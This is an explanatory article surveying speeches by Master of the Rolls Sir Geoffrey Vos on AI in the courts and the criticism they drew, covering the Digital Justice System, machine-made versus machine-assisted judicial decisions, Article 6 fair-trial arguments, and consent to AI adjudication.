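# Reception and criticism of Sir Geoffrey Vos's views on AI in the courts

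## What did Sir Geoffrey Vos say about AI and the courts?

The Master of the Rolls presides over the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal and is head of civil justice in England and Wales. The Judiciary of England and Wales, on its page *Master of the Rolls*, ranks the holder second among the country's judges. Sir Geoffrey Vos practised as a commercial barrister from 1977, became a High Court judge in 2009 and joined the Court of Appeal in 2013. He was Chancellor of the High Court from 2016 and Master of the Rolls from January 2021 until he retired on 31 October 2026, when Sir Colin Birss succeeded him.

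Two parts of Vos's agenda drew most of the responses. One is the Digital Justice System, his plan to link online advice, mediation and complaint services with the courts. It aims to have most disputes end at the pre-action stage, when parties try to settle before court proceedings begin. The Online Procedure Rule Committee, which Vos chaired, governs the system. Parliament created the committee in the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022.

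Vos also discussed AI in judicial decisions. In a machine-made decision, an AI system decides the case without a human judge. In a machine-assisted decision, a human judge formally decides after using AI for research, a draft or a recommended outcome. Vos made predictions about both, sometimes in a single sentence, so it helps to check which one he meant.

### From "very minor" decisions to "inevitable"

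In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, Vos told a meeting of commercial-court judges in Sydney that AI would be used in litigation to distil precedents and bring about settlements, as Vos (2026) recalled in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*.

On 19 April 2023, five weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Vos gave the McNair Lecture at Lincoln's Inn, *The future of London as a pre-eminent dispute resolution centre* (2023). It was mostly about commercial litigation, but he also said that AI may "at some stage" take some judicial decisions, "at first, very minor" ones, though this was still a long way off. He said the parties must know which decisions come from judges and which from machines, and must always be able to appeal to a human judge. He thought public confidence would limit what machines could decide, and that people were unlikely ever to let one decide on the welfare of a child.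 That June, in his *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2023) to the Law Society of Scotland, he repeated the prediction and both requirements, and added that parties to commercial and compensation disputes might come to trust machine-made decisions sooner than many expected.

In his November 2024 Blackstone Lecture at Oxford, *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, Vos placed decisions along a spectrum. At one end are broadly mechanical decisions, such as the amount of a pension or of damages for an injury. At the other are decisions that depend on human empathy, such as whether to remove a child from its parents, whether to switch off a life support machine, or how far provocation should lessen the seriousness of a murder. For the more complex legal questions in between, he warned that an AI may soon write in minutes a judgment that a human would need days or even weeks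 to check. A judge without that time may have to accept the result, and the machine would then have effectively made a decision it was only meant to assist.

Six months later, in his *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025) at Durham University, Vos revised what he called his "perhaps too unequivocal" statement that people would never accept machines making empathetic decisions about their lives. Others had persuaded him that some people, though certainly not all, might prefer a machine because it takes the emotion out of a custody dispute or the end of a life. He remembered a school debate in which the prevailing view was that nobody would ever accept speed cameras.

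In his best-known comparison, Vos told the Legal Geek conference in October 2025 that AI is a tool like a chain saw, a helicopter or a slicing machine, very useful in the right hands and very dangerous in the wrong ones (*What a difference a year makes*, 2025). He said lawyers and judges should understand what a language model does, keep private data out of public models, and check the output. But he did not think careful use settled what society wants AI to do in judicial decision-making, a question he called "truly difficult" and said had occupied him constantly for a year.

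At the Old Bailey in February 2026, Vos (2026) argued in *Justice for all, justice for the accused* that people are "likely actively to want" machines to decide at least their minor disputes once they understand how much quicker and cheaper that would be. Most people, he argued, will accept a rougher answer in a dispute about £50 than in one about millions. He also expected far more cases, because almost every litigant in person (someone who conducts a case without a lawyer) now starts with a chatbot, which can turn a mass of documents into an arguable claim for free. He thought it pointless to dwell on hallucinations (false output that an AI system presents as fact, such as an invented court case) because they would very likely soon disappear.

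Vos used his strongest wording in Edinburgh on 30 April 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) said it is "now inevitable" that "basic economics" will lead to machines informing or directing routine judicial decisions. The claim is less drastic than it sounds because it includes decisions that machines only assist. He then went further, predicting that dedicated programmes will decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges. At first this will happen only where the parties agree, but he said their agreement "will rapidly become automatic".

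In Sydney on 18 August 2026, ten weeks before he retired, Vos said that lawyers and judges had no choice but to embrace AI wholeheartedly. He also called it inevitable that AI would be the judicial decision-maker "in some fields in some places", whereas in 2023 he had said only that this "may" happen. His timetable had hardly changed, though. He guessed in the same lecture that even the use of AI to advise judges on outcomes was "some way ahead" in common law countries.

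### Three factors, and the example of personal injury damages

In the Blackstone Lecture, Vos gave three factors for deciding what a machine should calculate and what it should not: human confidence in the technology, pressure from the higher cost of using humans, and ethics or fundamental human rights. He returned repeatedly to the example of assessing damages for personal injury. This means setting the sum, not deciding who was at fault, and courts do it largely by looking at earlier awards for similar injuries.

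Vos expected people to become fairly relaxed about machines calculating compensation, because the algorithms would be fairly transparent and people could appeal to a human judge. He cited in support a report by Le Club des Juristes, a group of French lawyers and academics, which recommended considering algorithms for compensation claims. According to Vos, the group regarded the assessment as very much a mechanical exercise once the machine has access to every relevant recent decision. Confidence in a court is hard to measure, however, because about half of all litigants lose, as Vos pointed out in Durham.

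Vos told Legal Geek that an AI would need a couple of minutes for the task, while the wait for a hearing and a judge's decision "might be more like two years". He said nobody could really tell him why AI should not do it.

Cost is an odd item in a list of what makes a decision acceptable, and Vos did not treat it as a justification. He said it pushes decisions towards machines whether or not people have agreed that machines should make them. If the law required a judge's approval for every award a machine proposed, reworking each calculation would remove most of the saving, while signing a long list without checking it would make the human decision a formality. Vos credited Marc Clément, a French administrative judge, with seeing how easily such unchecked approval gets round European rules against automated decisions.

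The third factor, rights, holds Vos back even in this easy case. If a government department uses AI to set a pension, the pensioner can challenge the result in court. But after a court's decision and any appeal, a litigant has no further recourse. Vos observed that Parliament is unlikely to change the law to reverse one ordinary award of damages. He also imagined an injured pedestrian upset at receiving less from the machine than expected, so even decisions at the mechanical end of the spectrum can stir emotion. The example passes on confidence and easily on cost, but speed and accuracy cannot settle the question of rights. Vos concluded in Sydney that courts cannot abandon human judges without legislation, however attractive it might be to have damages assessed in minutes.

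### The limits he attached

Vos always attached limits to the prediction, but the limits changed. In 2023 he required disclosure and an appeal to a human judge, but not the parties' consent.

In the Blackstone Lecture, Vos rejected consent as a safeguard. He said requiring it would serve "no practical purpose" because businesses and governments could collect it as routinely as websites collect agreement to cookies. He did not think telling people in advance would solve the problem either. He suggested instead a new fundamental right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence, but admitted that those decisions would be hard to identify.

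Vos introduced the idea of consent in 2026. At the Old Bailey, he said that human judges must be central to final decisions affecting people's lives, and that people have a fundamental right to a human decision on final outcomes, "at least unless they have accepted some other method of determination in advance". In Edinburgh he set out his conditions in full, saying that people should give up a human judicial decision only "with their eyes open", with fully informed consent, and after Parliament has changed the law following a careful debate. In Sydney he gave consent its own section of the lecture and tied it to the rule of law. His position on consent stems from his doubt that a machine could ever satisfy Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law.

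Vos's stress on *fully informed* consent may answer his own worry about cookies, but only partly, because he also expected agreement to become automatic. In 2023 he said there would "always" be an appeal to a human judge, but by August 2026 he expected people to disagree about such appeals.

Vos saw no objection in principle to competent businesses genuinely consenting to an AI arbitrator, such as the one the American Arbitration Association announced in December 2025 for low-value construction disputes. In that scheme, a person reviews what the machine proposes before it takes effect. Vos took a very different view of imposing a machine on someone who had not agreed to it.

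### The prediction in the headline, the limits further down

Newspapers and legal news sites covered the speeches heavily and tended to lead with the prediction. After the Scottish speech of June 2023, GB News ran Montgomery's *AI machines 'could soon make legally binding decisions' in UK* (2023). Vos had said "at some stage", but the headline writer wrote "soon". Hinkley's *'Robo judges' could make legal rulings, says Master of the Rolls* did better because its subheading mentioned the appeal to a human. Vos had already remarked in the Scottish speech on how much robo-judges had captured legal journalists' imagination.

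The pattern continued in 2026, when Canadian Lawyer reported the Old Bailey speech under the headline *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes*. Local Government Lawyer's headline on the Edinburgh speech mentioned machines informing or directing routine decisions. After the Sydney speech, Legal Cheek published *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge*, and International Business Times UK published *The AI Judge Is Coming* (2026).

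Several of these headlines specified small disputes, but they left out consent, legislation and the human judge. The articles usually included these qualifications. Montgomery gave both of the 2023 controls near the top of the article, and Legal Cheek explained the difference between choosing a machine and having one imposed. None of the 23 comments under the Legal Cheek report mentions consent. Comment threads are poor evidence of public opinion, but this one suggests that the qualification made little impression on readers.

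Other editors included both halves. On 19 August 2026, the day after the Sydney lecture, Neilson (2026), in *'Work with the grain'*, led with the call to embrace AI, while Sinha (2026), in *UK judge says AI will decide cases*, put the warning about machine-made justice in the same headline. Global Legal Post's *AI will make judicial decisions with avenue to appeal to humans* had done much the same in 2023. New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) opened with the need to preserve justice for humans. Readers of that report and of Canadian Lawyer's headline could have formed opposite ideas of Vos's position from the same speech.

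### Who responded

Some people responded to Vos by name. Others discussed the same ideas without mentioning him, so their arguments are relevant to his views but are not replies to him.

Among judges, Vos's closest exchange was with Andrew Bell, Chief Justice of New South Wales, and had been going on since 2022. Lord Neuberger, a former Master of the Rolls, spoke about machine decisions in 2023, but the reporter made the connection to Vos's McNair Lecture in Global Legal Post's *London disputes market would benefit from change*. Scottish Legal News reported that Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, had written in *The Daily Telegraph* about AI and judging in general. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) covered the approach Birss set out shortly before taking over.

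The academics include John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, who was due to lecture in Sydney in September 2025. The NSW Bar Association's notice for the lecture, *What's wrong with AI judges?* (2025), does not mention Vos. Practitioners answered Vos more directly. The president of the Law Society of New South Wales named him in a message to members, *The future of justice in 'the machine age'* (2026), within a week of Vos's Sydney lecture.

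Vos ended his remarks at the Old Bailey by leaving his questions to a panel. The panel, pictured in the Law Gazette, included Andrea Coomber KC of the Howard League for Penal Reform, the legal technology writer Richard Susskind and the former justice secretary David Gauke. Serving ministers have said much less publicly in direct response to Vos.

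## Would Vos's digital system help ordinary people with legal problems?

Most people would meet the Digital Justice System before any other part of Vos's agenda, because it deals with disputes before they reach a judge. In *The Digital Justice System*, Vos (2025) estimated that England and Wales have some 15 million civil, family and tribunal disputes a year. He admitted that this figure may be only rough, but 1,800 full-time judges could plainly never resolve them all. Ombudsman schemes, mediation and arbitration portals, the official portal for injury claims and advice sites such as Advicenow already deal with many disputes. But nobody has connected these services properly, and Vos said research showed that most people's biggest difficulty is finding the right one.

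### From an online question to a court

The Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Inclusion Framework and Pre-Action Model for the Digital Justice System*, which the committee put out for consultation in July 2025, sets out how the services should fit together. It is abstract, so it helps to imagine how a tenant who has lost her job and fallen behind with the rent would use the services.

1. She describes her problem to an online service, perhaps an advice site. Vos expected AI to help diagnose the problem and direct her. If she starts in the wrong place, the service should send her, and her data, to a better one.
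2. An adviser explains her legal position and how she might resolve the problem without going to court. The adviser should also check for signs of abuse and for anything that needs urgent protection.
3. A mediator, ombudsman or other neutral service tries to settle the dispute. She and her landlord should share information and narrow down what they disagree about, while the service explains the options and guards against an imbalance of power.
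4. If that fails, her information passes electronically into the court's own system, so that she does not have to start again. The 2022 Act allows the committee to make rules letting the court take account of what each side did, or failed to do, beforehand.

The committee wants human oversight of every decision with legal consequences, and the option of human review. The plan therefore does not depend on decisions made by machines, although Vos often discussed the two together.

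The committee cannot yet enforce these standards against private providers. It hopes they will comply to win customers' trust, and it may later make compliance a condition of appearing on official lists or of exchanging data with the courts.

### Madge's objections

In early 2021, soon after Vos took office, Nic Madge analysed his ideas in *Legal Action*, the magazine of the Legal Action Group. Madge thought Vos likely to be the most radical Master of the Rolls since the Judicature Acts of 1873 and 1881. He drew mainly on a lecture at Harvard in December 2020, in which Vos had called for "a single point of online entry for every dispute". Madge agreed that the civil courts needed fundamental reform, since they were slow and expensive and legal aid was rarely available, but he asked what would happen to access to justice.

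Madge's sharpest criticism was of how Vos simplified disputes. Vos had said that the issue in most cases is really very simple, and one of his examples was whether a defendant had paid the mortgage instalments due. Madge replied that this is not generally the important question when a lender tries to repossess a home. The court usually has to decide whether the borrower can pay off the arrears within a reasonable period and so keep the home, and software that looked for the simplest issue could miss that question.

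He also asked who would be able to use the system. About 96% of households had internet access, but only 84% of people, and 53% of those aged 65 and over, could get online with a smartphone. He argued that someone using a library computer is not on equal terms with an opponent who has a computer at home. Online forms are even harder for people with dyslexia, mental health problems or limited English. Madge added that small claims which look hopeless on paper can become compelling once a litigant in person explains them aloud. He suggested that legal aid might cover "special litigation needs", much as schools assess children for special educational needs.

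He also disagreed that low-value claims are minor. A claim for £3,900 was worth more than a year's income to someone on income support.

### What the consultation brought in

Access-to-justice charities had raised digital exclusion before the committee existed. Before Vos became Master of the Rolls, the law reform charity JUSTICE (2018) wanted people to be able to move easily between online services, paper, and help by telephone or face to face. The Public Law Project (2021), commenting on the Bill that created the committee, sought clear assurances for the 16% of the UK population without basic digital skills. It also asked for committee members with experience of digital inclusion. It largely got this, because Sarah Stephens, the member from the advice sector, leads the committee's work on inclusion.

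Neither charity appears to have published a reply to the Online Procedure Rule Committee's 2025 consultation, though either may have sent one, since the committee has not named the 47 respondents. In its summary, the *Digital justice system* page, the committee reported that advice organisations were among them and that most respondents supported its aims. Respondents disagreed about the means. Some feared that too many competing services would confuse people and thought one clear route provided by the government might be better. Some wanted the committee to supervise providers directly, while others warned that heavy standards would drive out small firms and start-ups.

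Several professional bodies published replies to the committee's document, mostly without arguing with Vos personally. The Bar Council, which represents barristers and referred to Vos only as the Master of the Rolls, found the aims "difficult to gainsay" but doubted that anyone would pay for them. It asked whether any existing provider met the draft standards, and how the price of a mediation would change if the mediator had to build the necessary data systems. It also questioned the legal basis, asking whether a barrister who discussed a possession case on a video call would come under the committee's jurisdiction. It objected to the committee's prediction that private companies would be the pioneers, because underfunded charities do much of the work in this field and might take offence.

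Resolution's *Inclusion Framework and Pre-Action Model for the Digital Justice System* (2025) raised the same problem for family disputes. Resolution, a family lawyers' group, welcomed the non-digital routes but could not tell whether, without public money, private providers would meet the standards or drop out. At the launch in July, the Law Society Gazette reported, Birss had predicted that providers would adopt the data standard because they could not communicate with the courts without it, and he compared it to the USB plug. That is a good reason for a claims portal that regularly sends cases to court, but a much weaker one for an advice charity that rarely does.

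Other respondents had narrower complaints. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, thought many of the principles duplicated existing court rules. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) called for stronger guidance on AI and data collection in its *Inclusion Framework and Pre-action Model for the Digital Justice System* (2025). The Ombudsman Association's *Inclusion Framework and Pre-Action Model for the Digital Justice System* (2025) is a letter addressed to Vos. In its published summary, the association asked for standards that reflect best practice rather than a minimum, and preferred to call the pre-action stage "early resolution".

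The Law Society, which represents solicitors, also responded, according to its *OPRC consultation on new inclusion framework and pre-action model* (2025). It had published its own plan a month before the consultation opened. That plan, the *21st Century Justice Final Report* (2025), recommended "one trusted entry point" for people with a legal need, a government-built "solutions explorer" that would direct them to the right service. Brett Dixon, the society's deputy vice-president, told the launch event that there were "more similarities than differences" between the two plans. Dixon also sat on Vos's committee, so he was not an independent judge of its plan, and the two plans differ on the entry point.

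### "Much misunderstood"

Vos complained in *Launch of Public Engagement Document* (2025) that the Digital Justice System had been "much misunderstood". He said some people thought the government would build one vast, costly website for everybody's disputes, when the plan was "the exact antithesis of that". His description of the 2025 plan is accurate, but he had asked for a single point of entry in 2020, so the confusion was partly understandable.

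Vos later ruled out a government-funded version. When Lord Bellamy, a former justice minister, asked him about a national system of online triage, he replied that it was "not feasible for the government to fund a universal point of entry", according to Legal Futures' *Access to justice is improving, says Master of the Rolls*. Respondents who wanted one clear government route were therefore asking for something Vos had already ruled out.

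Vos gave a firmer answer on digital exclusion, telling the same peers that there would always be paper alternatives. The 2022 Act supports him, because it lets anyone without a lawyer opt out of rules that require a case to be conducted electronically. According to the Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes of meeting on 17 November 2025* (2025), court staff will enter the details from a paper form into the digital system and keep a copy in case of mistakes. The case will then follow the same track as any other, which largely addresses Madge's fear that the old system would become second-class justice.

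However, it does so only in court. At the pre-action stage, where Vos wanted most disputes to end, the draft framework says only that providers should offer help by telephone or in person. People who struggle online therefore have the weakest guarantee of help at the stage they are most likely to use.

Vos told the peers that compulsory telephone mediation was settling about 38% of small claims. The old voluntary scheme had a higher success rate, 50%, but settled far fewer cases overall. He warned that people must not give up their legal rights under pressure to mediate, which he said often happened in family cases when one side lacked proper advice. The plan therefore depends on good advice. Vos hoped that legal aid would eventually pay for online advice, but it was not yet doing so at the July 2025 launch.

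### What the courts had delivered

Even a perfect pre-action service cannot send a file to the court electronically unless the court has a system to receive it. The court modernisation programme began in 2016 and was meant to take four years. When it closed in March 2025, only 23% of civil cases in the county court were digital from end to end. Legal Futures' *MR* (2025) reported that Vos told MPs this was "very disappointing".

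The court service preferred a figure of 61%, which it reached by counting the tasks that judges perform. On that measure, a three-day boundary trial counts the same as a two-minute online application, and Vos said the statistic "does not really mean anything". He thought that a few million pounds, rather than hundreds of millions, could raise the digital share of cases to 90%. Even then, judges would still work largely on paper, because most of the extra cases would be bulk claims, which seldom reach a judge, and the remaining tenth would be the complicated cases that do.

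Progress since then has been slow. The committee paused its pre-action work in November 2025 because it lacked the staff and money. In February 2026 its members were unhappy to learn that the court service was building two separate systems for property cases, according to the Online Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes of meeting on 16 February 2026* (2026). The committee had promised to respond to the consultation by early 2026, but in its *Statement on future priorities and next steps* (2026), from the end of July, it was still promising a response, to accompany a voluntary and non-binding code of practice. For now, the respondents who wanted real supervision will not get it.

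The first core rules came into force on 7 September 2026, with rules for possession claims due to follow. In July, property barristers at Gatehouse Chambers (2026), who named Vos as the committee's chairman, had described the change as "a slow, albeit welcome, evolution". Madge, by contrast, had accused Vos five years earlier of wanting to uproot every tree in the forest.

### The flood of AI-written claims

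While the committee was drafting its rules, people with legal problems were already turning to chatbots. Vos found lawyers reluctant to see the benefits of this kind of technology. In January 2025 he spoke at the launch of JUSTICE's report *AI in Our Justice System*. A week later he said that some of the lawyers there had nodded vigorously at the risks of AI, but froze when someone suggested that lawyers might have to use it to make advice and dispute resolution cheaper. He wanted to bring the sceptics and the enthusiasts closer together.

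At the Old Bailey a year later, Vos said that the increase in claims he expected from free AI help had already begun, according to the Law Society Gazette. Such help improves access to justice for people who could never afford a lawyer, provided somebody can hear their cases.

Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court justice, doubted that the courts could cope. In 2016 he had recommended an online court and a committee to write its rules, and Briggs (2026), in *AI and Civil Justice*, complained that the committee had still not issued any final rules. He predicted a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims by litigants in person. He gave no figures, but reasoned that an AI system can draft a claim in seconds, while court staff and judges take far longer to read and answer it.

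More judges would help, but Briggs could not see who would pay for them. The civil courts used to make a surplus of about £100 million a year, but it disappeared in the pandemic, and the backlog of criminal cases has a stronger claim to public money. He also ruled out raising court fees to deter claimants. The remaining option was AI. Vos had called AI just a tool, and Briggs, naming him, agreed "only up to a point". Using AI for summaries, research and case management would speed up a process that humans still run, but in his view not nearly enough.

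Briggs asked whether AI should decide some cases itself. He guessed that the average taxpayer might let a robot settle a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a human judge if they could lose their liberty, their home or access to their children, or face financial ruin. He thought the threshold would be hard to define and might move. He insisted that the public should set it, because he thought judges should not decide whether robots replace them.

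Vos and Briggs both expected machines to start with small disputes, but they defined "small" differently. At the Old Bailey, Vos gave an example comparing £50 with millions, whereas Briggs looked at what a person stands to lose. The two measures can give very different results, as in the case of Madge's claimant, who had £3,900 at stake. Briggs would also leave possession of a home to a human judge, yet the committee's new rules will apply first to possession claims.

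Briggs was also uneasy about machine-assisted decisions. He asked whether litigants really get the human judge that the public expects if the judge only approves an AI's plan and reviews its draft judgment, and how judges would keep up their skills. He wanted the rule-makers to settle such questions in advance, and pointed to Brazil, where the courts have a backlog of about 80 million cases. Judges there must take training before they use AI, and the court's internal system must record each use even if the judge does not mention it in the decision.

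The government has so far argued for assistance. On 15 September 2026 the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told City lawyers that "we have no choice but to embrace the opportunities" of AI. Vos had said something close to this in Sydney a month before, though the report by Rose (2026), *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*, does not mention Vos. Sackman warned of a "two-tier system" in which large law firms with the latest AI argue cases in courts "stuck in the analogue age". Her ministry was adopting transcription and case-summary tools for judges, and she asked whether AI could also guide people to human legal advice. Briggs had said that these kinds of tools would not be enough.

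## Can a decision made or drafted by a machine be a fair trial?

Briggs had asked whether litigants still get a human judge if the judge only approves an AI's work. The legal answer depends largely on Article 6, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998 and which requires an independent and impartial tribunal. If a machine cannot be such a tribunal, a decision it makes breaches Article 6 however accurate it is. Vos came to think that a machine probably cannot be one.

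### How Vos reached his view of Article 6

In the Blackstone Lecture of November 2024, Vos doubted that Article 6 covered the problem. He thought AI decisions might one day be demonstrably fair and impartial, and he found it hard to say that a tribunal was not independent if a human judge made the decision with a machine's advice. He therefore suggested a new right to human consideration.

By May 2025 he had changed his mind. At Durham, Vos argued in four steps:

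1. Judicial decisions are the last resort, or "the end of the road".
2. A machine's answers always depend on its programming and training. Developers can train it to mimic independence, but it cannot actually be independent.
3. A machine has no human emotions, so it cannot show empathy or mercy.
4. A machine is therefore probably not an independent and impartial tribunal.

The point about last resort explains why the question matters, but it only supports having a human judge at the end of the process. Vos acknowledged this, saying that if litigants can always appeal to a human, many people will ask why a machine should not make the routine decisions first.

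One could reply to the point about training that upbringing and education shape human judges too. Vos conceded this, and answered that people already allow for such differences when they call a human independent and impartial. But that only describes how people use the words now. Mercy is a fine quality in a judge, but it is not obviously part of being impartial, since a judge who feels sorry for one parent in a custody dispute may be less impartial.

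Vos had better arguments for human judges that did not depend on Article 6. Many legal questions have no single right answer, and he said experiments abroad had shown machines giving equally compelling reasons for opposite results. He also feared the law would stop developing if machines made all the decisions.

Vos said at Durham that he could see both sides of the Article 6 question. By the time of his Sydney lecture in August, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), he thought that an AI could "probably never" qualify. That June, in *AI in Arbitration* (2026), he had argued that whether or not he was right about Article 6, the right to a human decision is deeply entrenched in the British constitution and only legislation could change it. This argument is firmer for now because nobody has to settle what "independent" means. But Parliament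 can pass such legislation, and in Edinburgh Vos had said he expected pressure to amend even the European rules.

English courts already let an algorithm make the first decision in one small matter. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, explains that when a defendant in Online Civil Money Claims, a digital court service, admits a debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments. Anyone dissatisfied can ask a judge to reconsider. This is close to the routine machine-made decision that Vos had in mind, with a human judge available afterwards, although nobody disputes the debt itself by that stage.

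### Who pushed back

Vos mentioned "push back" against the Blackstone Lecture but did not say who it came from. He said at Durham that some people had persuaded him a litigant might prefer a machine even in a custody case. Their argument weakens his point about empathy, because some litigants may want a decision made without empathy, but the argument does not show that a machine satisfies Article 6.

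Others disputed his legal conclusion. Solicitor News quoted Vos on whether an AI could be an Article 6 tribunal: "Some say yes, others say no." He did not say who held these views, then or in June 2026 or in Sydney, and nobody appears to have published a reply to him arguing that an AI could be one. The nearest published arguments are by academics writing years before the Blackstone Lecture, and Meliniotis answers them.

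The critics who named Vos in print were more worried about machines than he was. Raisul Islam Sourav, a doctoral student at the University of Galway, objected to machine-made decisions even in small cases in an article for The Conversation, which Stuff republished as *Why AI shouldn't decide simple court cases* (2026). He argued against Vos's spectrum on the grounds that people decide which cases count as simple, and that a benefits claim can look straightforward on paper but have serious consequences for the claimant. He feared a two-tier system in which some citizens appear before a judge and machines process the rest. In his view, only the first group would be exercising their rights under Article 6.

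Sourav fairly reported that Vos had asked for a debate about rights. But Sourav relied on speeches from 2024 and 2025, before Vos made consent a condition. If everyone can choose a human judge, the two-tier objection depends on why some people would choose the machine.

Mackenzie (2025) was more sympathetic in *AI as a tool*, a newsletter for adjudicators. He set out the reasons for caution Vos gave at Legal Geek, including the fear that machines would freeze the law at one moment in the history of human thought. Mackenzie thought the central issue was discretion, which can be an act of compassion and which he said politicians often fail to appreciate.

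In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley proposes a different basis for a right to a human judge, reading Article 6 in the light of human dignity, including protection from dehumanisation. She developed the argument with Mimi Zou, her co-author on *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). Their abstract does not mention Vos, but the approach avoids a weakness in his argument. He has to show that a machine lacks something a tribunal needs, whereas an argument from dignity can start with how the court treats the litigant.

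### Reasons that nobody can trace

A losing party usually wants to know why they lost. Dame Victoria Sharp, then President of the King's Bench Division, discussed this in her December 2025 Mayflower Lecture, *Artificial Reason and Algorithmic Process* (Sharp, 2025). She began with Sir Edward Coke, the seventeenth-century judge who told James I that deciding cases took an "artificial reason" which people acquire only through long study and experience.

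Sharp contrasted this with a neural network, which produces an answer through millions of weighted connections that even its engineers cannot follow as a chain of reasoning. Suppose such a system awards £18,000 for a back injury and the claimant asks why it was not more. The system will generate a plausible explanation, but the computations behind it may be unrelated to those behind the award. Researchers are working on ways to interpret these systems, but Sharp said the options for large networks remain limited.

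This matters under Article 6 because, as Sharp noted, a fair trial requires a reasoned decision. It also matters on appeal, because if the stated reasons are not the real ones, the appeal court may correct the explanation while the cause of the error remains. Sharp also asked who would be responsible for a bad decision: the judge who adopted it, the programmers, or whoever supplied the tool. She said people might still object that "no one is actually judging" even if an AI predicted every outcome perfectly.

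Sharp named Vos only in a footnote citing his 2024 speech on data protection, so her lecture is not a reply to his Article 6 argument. But it does raise a difficulty for his favourite example, injury damages, where he had expected algorithms to be fairly transparent. That is realistic for a published formula, which a claimant can rework by hand, but not for a language model that has learned from thousands of earlier awards. Vos accepted much of this at Durham, where he said it would become increasingly difficult to check a machine's method.

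Meliniotis, who runs a construction consultancy, writes in the journal *Amicus Curiae* about construction disputes and fully autonomous systems. He cites Sharp and Birss but does not name Vos. He argues that the state should enforce a decision only if a human can take responsibility for it and answer for it, and if the courts can still supervise the process. He does not rely on hallucinations or other technical faults, because he expects developers to fix them.

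Meliniotis considers two objections. One is the functionalist objection, represented by Horst Eidenmüller and Faidon Varesis, who wrote about arbitration in 2020. It holds that if a machine's decision is as good as a competent human's, its source should not matter in law. Meliniotis replies that a court does more than produce correct answers. It also forces the loser to obey, and he thinks the loser is owed a decision by someone who has listened and takes responsibility. This reply will persuade people who already believe that judging is a relationship between humans. A functionalist could answer that a litigant who gets a correct decision two years sooner, with a right of appeal, has lost very little.

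The realist objection, which Meliniotis attributes to John Zerilli and colleagues, is that human judges are opaque too. They may reach a conclusion first and find the reasons afterwards. Meliniotis does not claim that judges are always sincere or wise. He answers that litigants can challenge a particular judge, who can understand criticism and do better next time. He adds that different judges have different prejudices, whereas one AI system could repeat the same hidden bias in every case. This is his best point, because it holds even if the machine is no more biased than the average judge. His point about responsibility is weaker. Judges are rarely liable for their mistakes, as he admits, so their responsibility is largely professional and symbolic.

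### When the parties agree

Vos would use consent to avoid a conflict with Article 6. In Sydney, he wanted to preserve the right to a human decision except where people had given "freely and fully informed consent" to a decision by a machine. He modelled this on arbitration, in which the parties already choose the procedure, the law and the person who decides.

Vos's main example is the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which handles two-party construction disputes on documents alone. He dated its announcement to December 2025, but the association's press release is from 3 November. Meliniotis explains that the parties submit their claims and evidence, then confirm that the system has summarised them accurately. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues it. Because a human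 issues the award, the decision is machine-assisted, despite the system's name. Even if the system proved popular, we would not know whether people are willing to do without a human.

Vos's other example, eBay, comes closer. He said that it decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. But eBay's customers agree to its procedures when they accept the site's terms, much like clicking to accept cookies. Vos had dismissed that kind of consent as worthless in 2024.

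Vos accepted that competent businesses could agree to be bound by an award that no human had reviewed, but recognised that the loser might still challenge it in an English court on grounds of public policy. Meliniotis thinks the court should refuse to enforce such an award. The Arbitration Act 1996 treats an arbitrator's authority as personal, and he argues that an "expert" appointed to settle a dispute must be human too.

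The remaining argument rests on ordinary contract law. Businesses often agree to pay interest tied to the Bank of England's base rate, so they could also agree to pay whatever amount a machine sets. Meliniotis replies that the Bank does not hear two sides of a dispute and decide who is right. He would enforce a settlement that the parties reached after seeing the machine's answer, but not a promise to accept the answer in advance. No English court appears to have decided the point.

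His distinction is also useful for ordinary litigants. Vos estimates that a machine could decide a case in a couple of minutes and a judge in perhaps two years. An injured woman who cannot work and has rent to pay may understand that choice perfectly and still feel that she has none, while the defendant's insurer can afford to wait. Urgency alone cannot make her consent invalid, because people settle claims under the same pressure and courts enforce the settlements. But someone who settles knows the sum before she agrees to it, which she would not if she agreed in advance to accept the machine's decision.

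When the state runs both routes, it saves money if a litigant chooses the machine, and it also controls how long she must wait for a judge. A government could get almost everyone to consent to the machine just by letting the queue for a judge grow. Article 6 guarantees a hearing "within a reasonable time", so a court that made people wait too long would be breaching one of the article's protections to persuade them to give up another.

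In *AI in Arbitration*, Vos predicted that cost would settle the matter ("money will probably prevail"), but said he was not unduly worried because the parties to an arbitration choose their own process. That is reasonable for two companies with lawyers, but much less so for the people Sourav had in mind. Vos has not said how slow or expensive the human route can become before choosing the machine is no longer voluntary. At the Old Bailey, he even asked whether people should be able to agree to machine-made decisions in criminal cases, where a defendant in custody would have an especially strong reason to take the quicker route.

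Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, would always guarantee "effective access to a human judge", though access that comes only after several years is hardly effective. The guidelines would also make judicial power "the exclusive responsibility of the courts".

### A thousand recommendations

Keeping a human judge avoids the need for consent only if the judge really makes the decision. Marc Clément's warning about officials who approve without checking applies to judges too. In Sydney, Vos said the problem he found most difficult was where to draw the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions. He imagined a judge faced with 1,000 decisions, and thought pressure of time and money would inevitably lead the judge to approve what the machine recommended.

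If the judge spends ten minutes checking each recommendation, the batch of 1,000 takes about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Ten minutes may be enough to compare a proposed award with a short medical report and a few earlier cases. At one minute each, the batch takes about 17 hours, but the judge can read little more than the names and the sum. The judge's signature doesn't show how long the check took.

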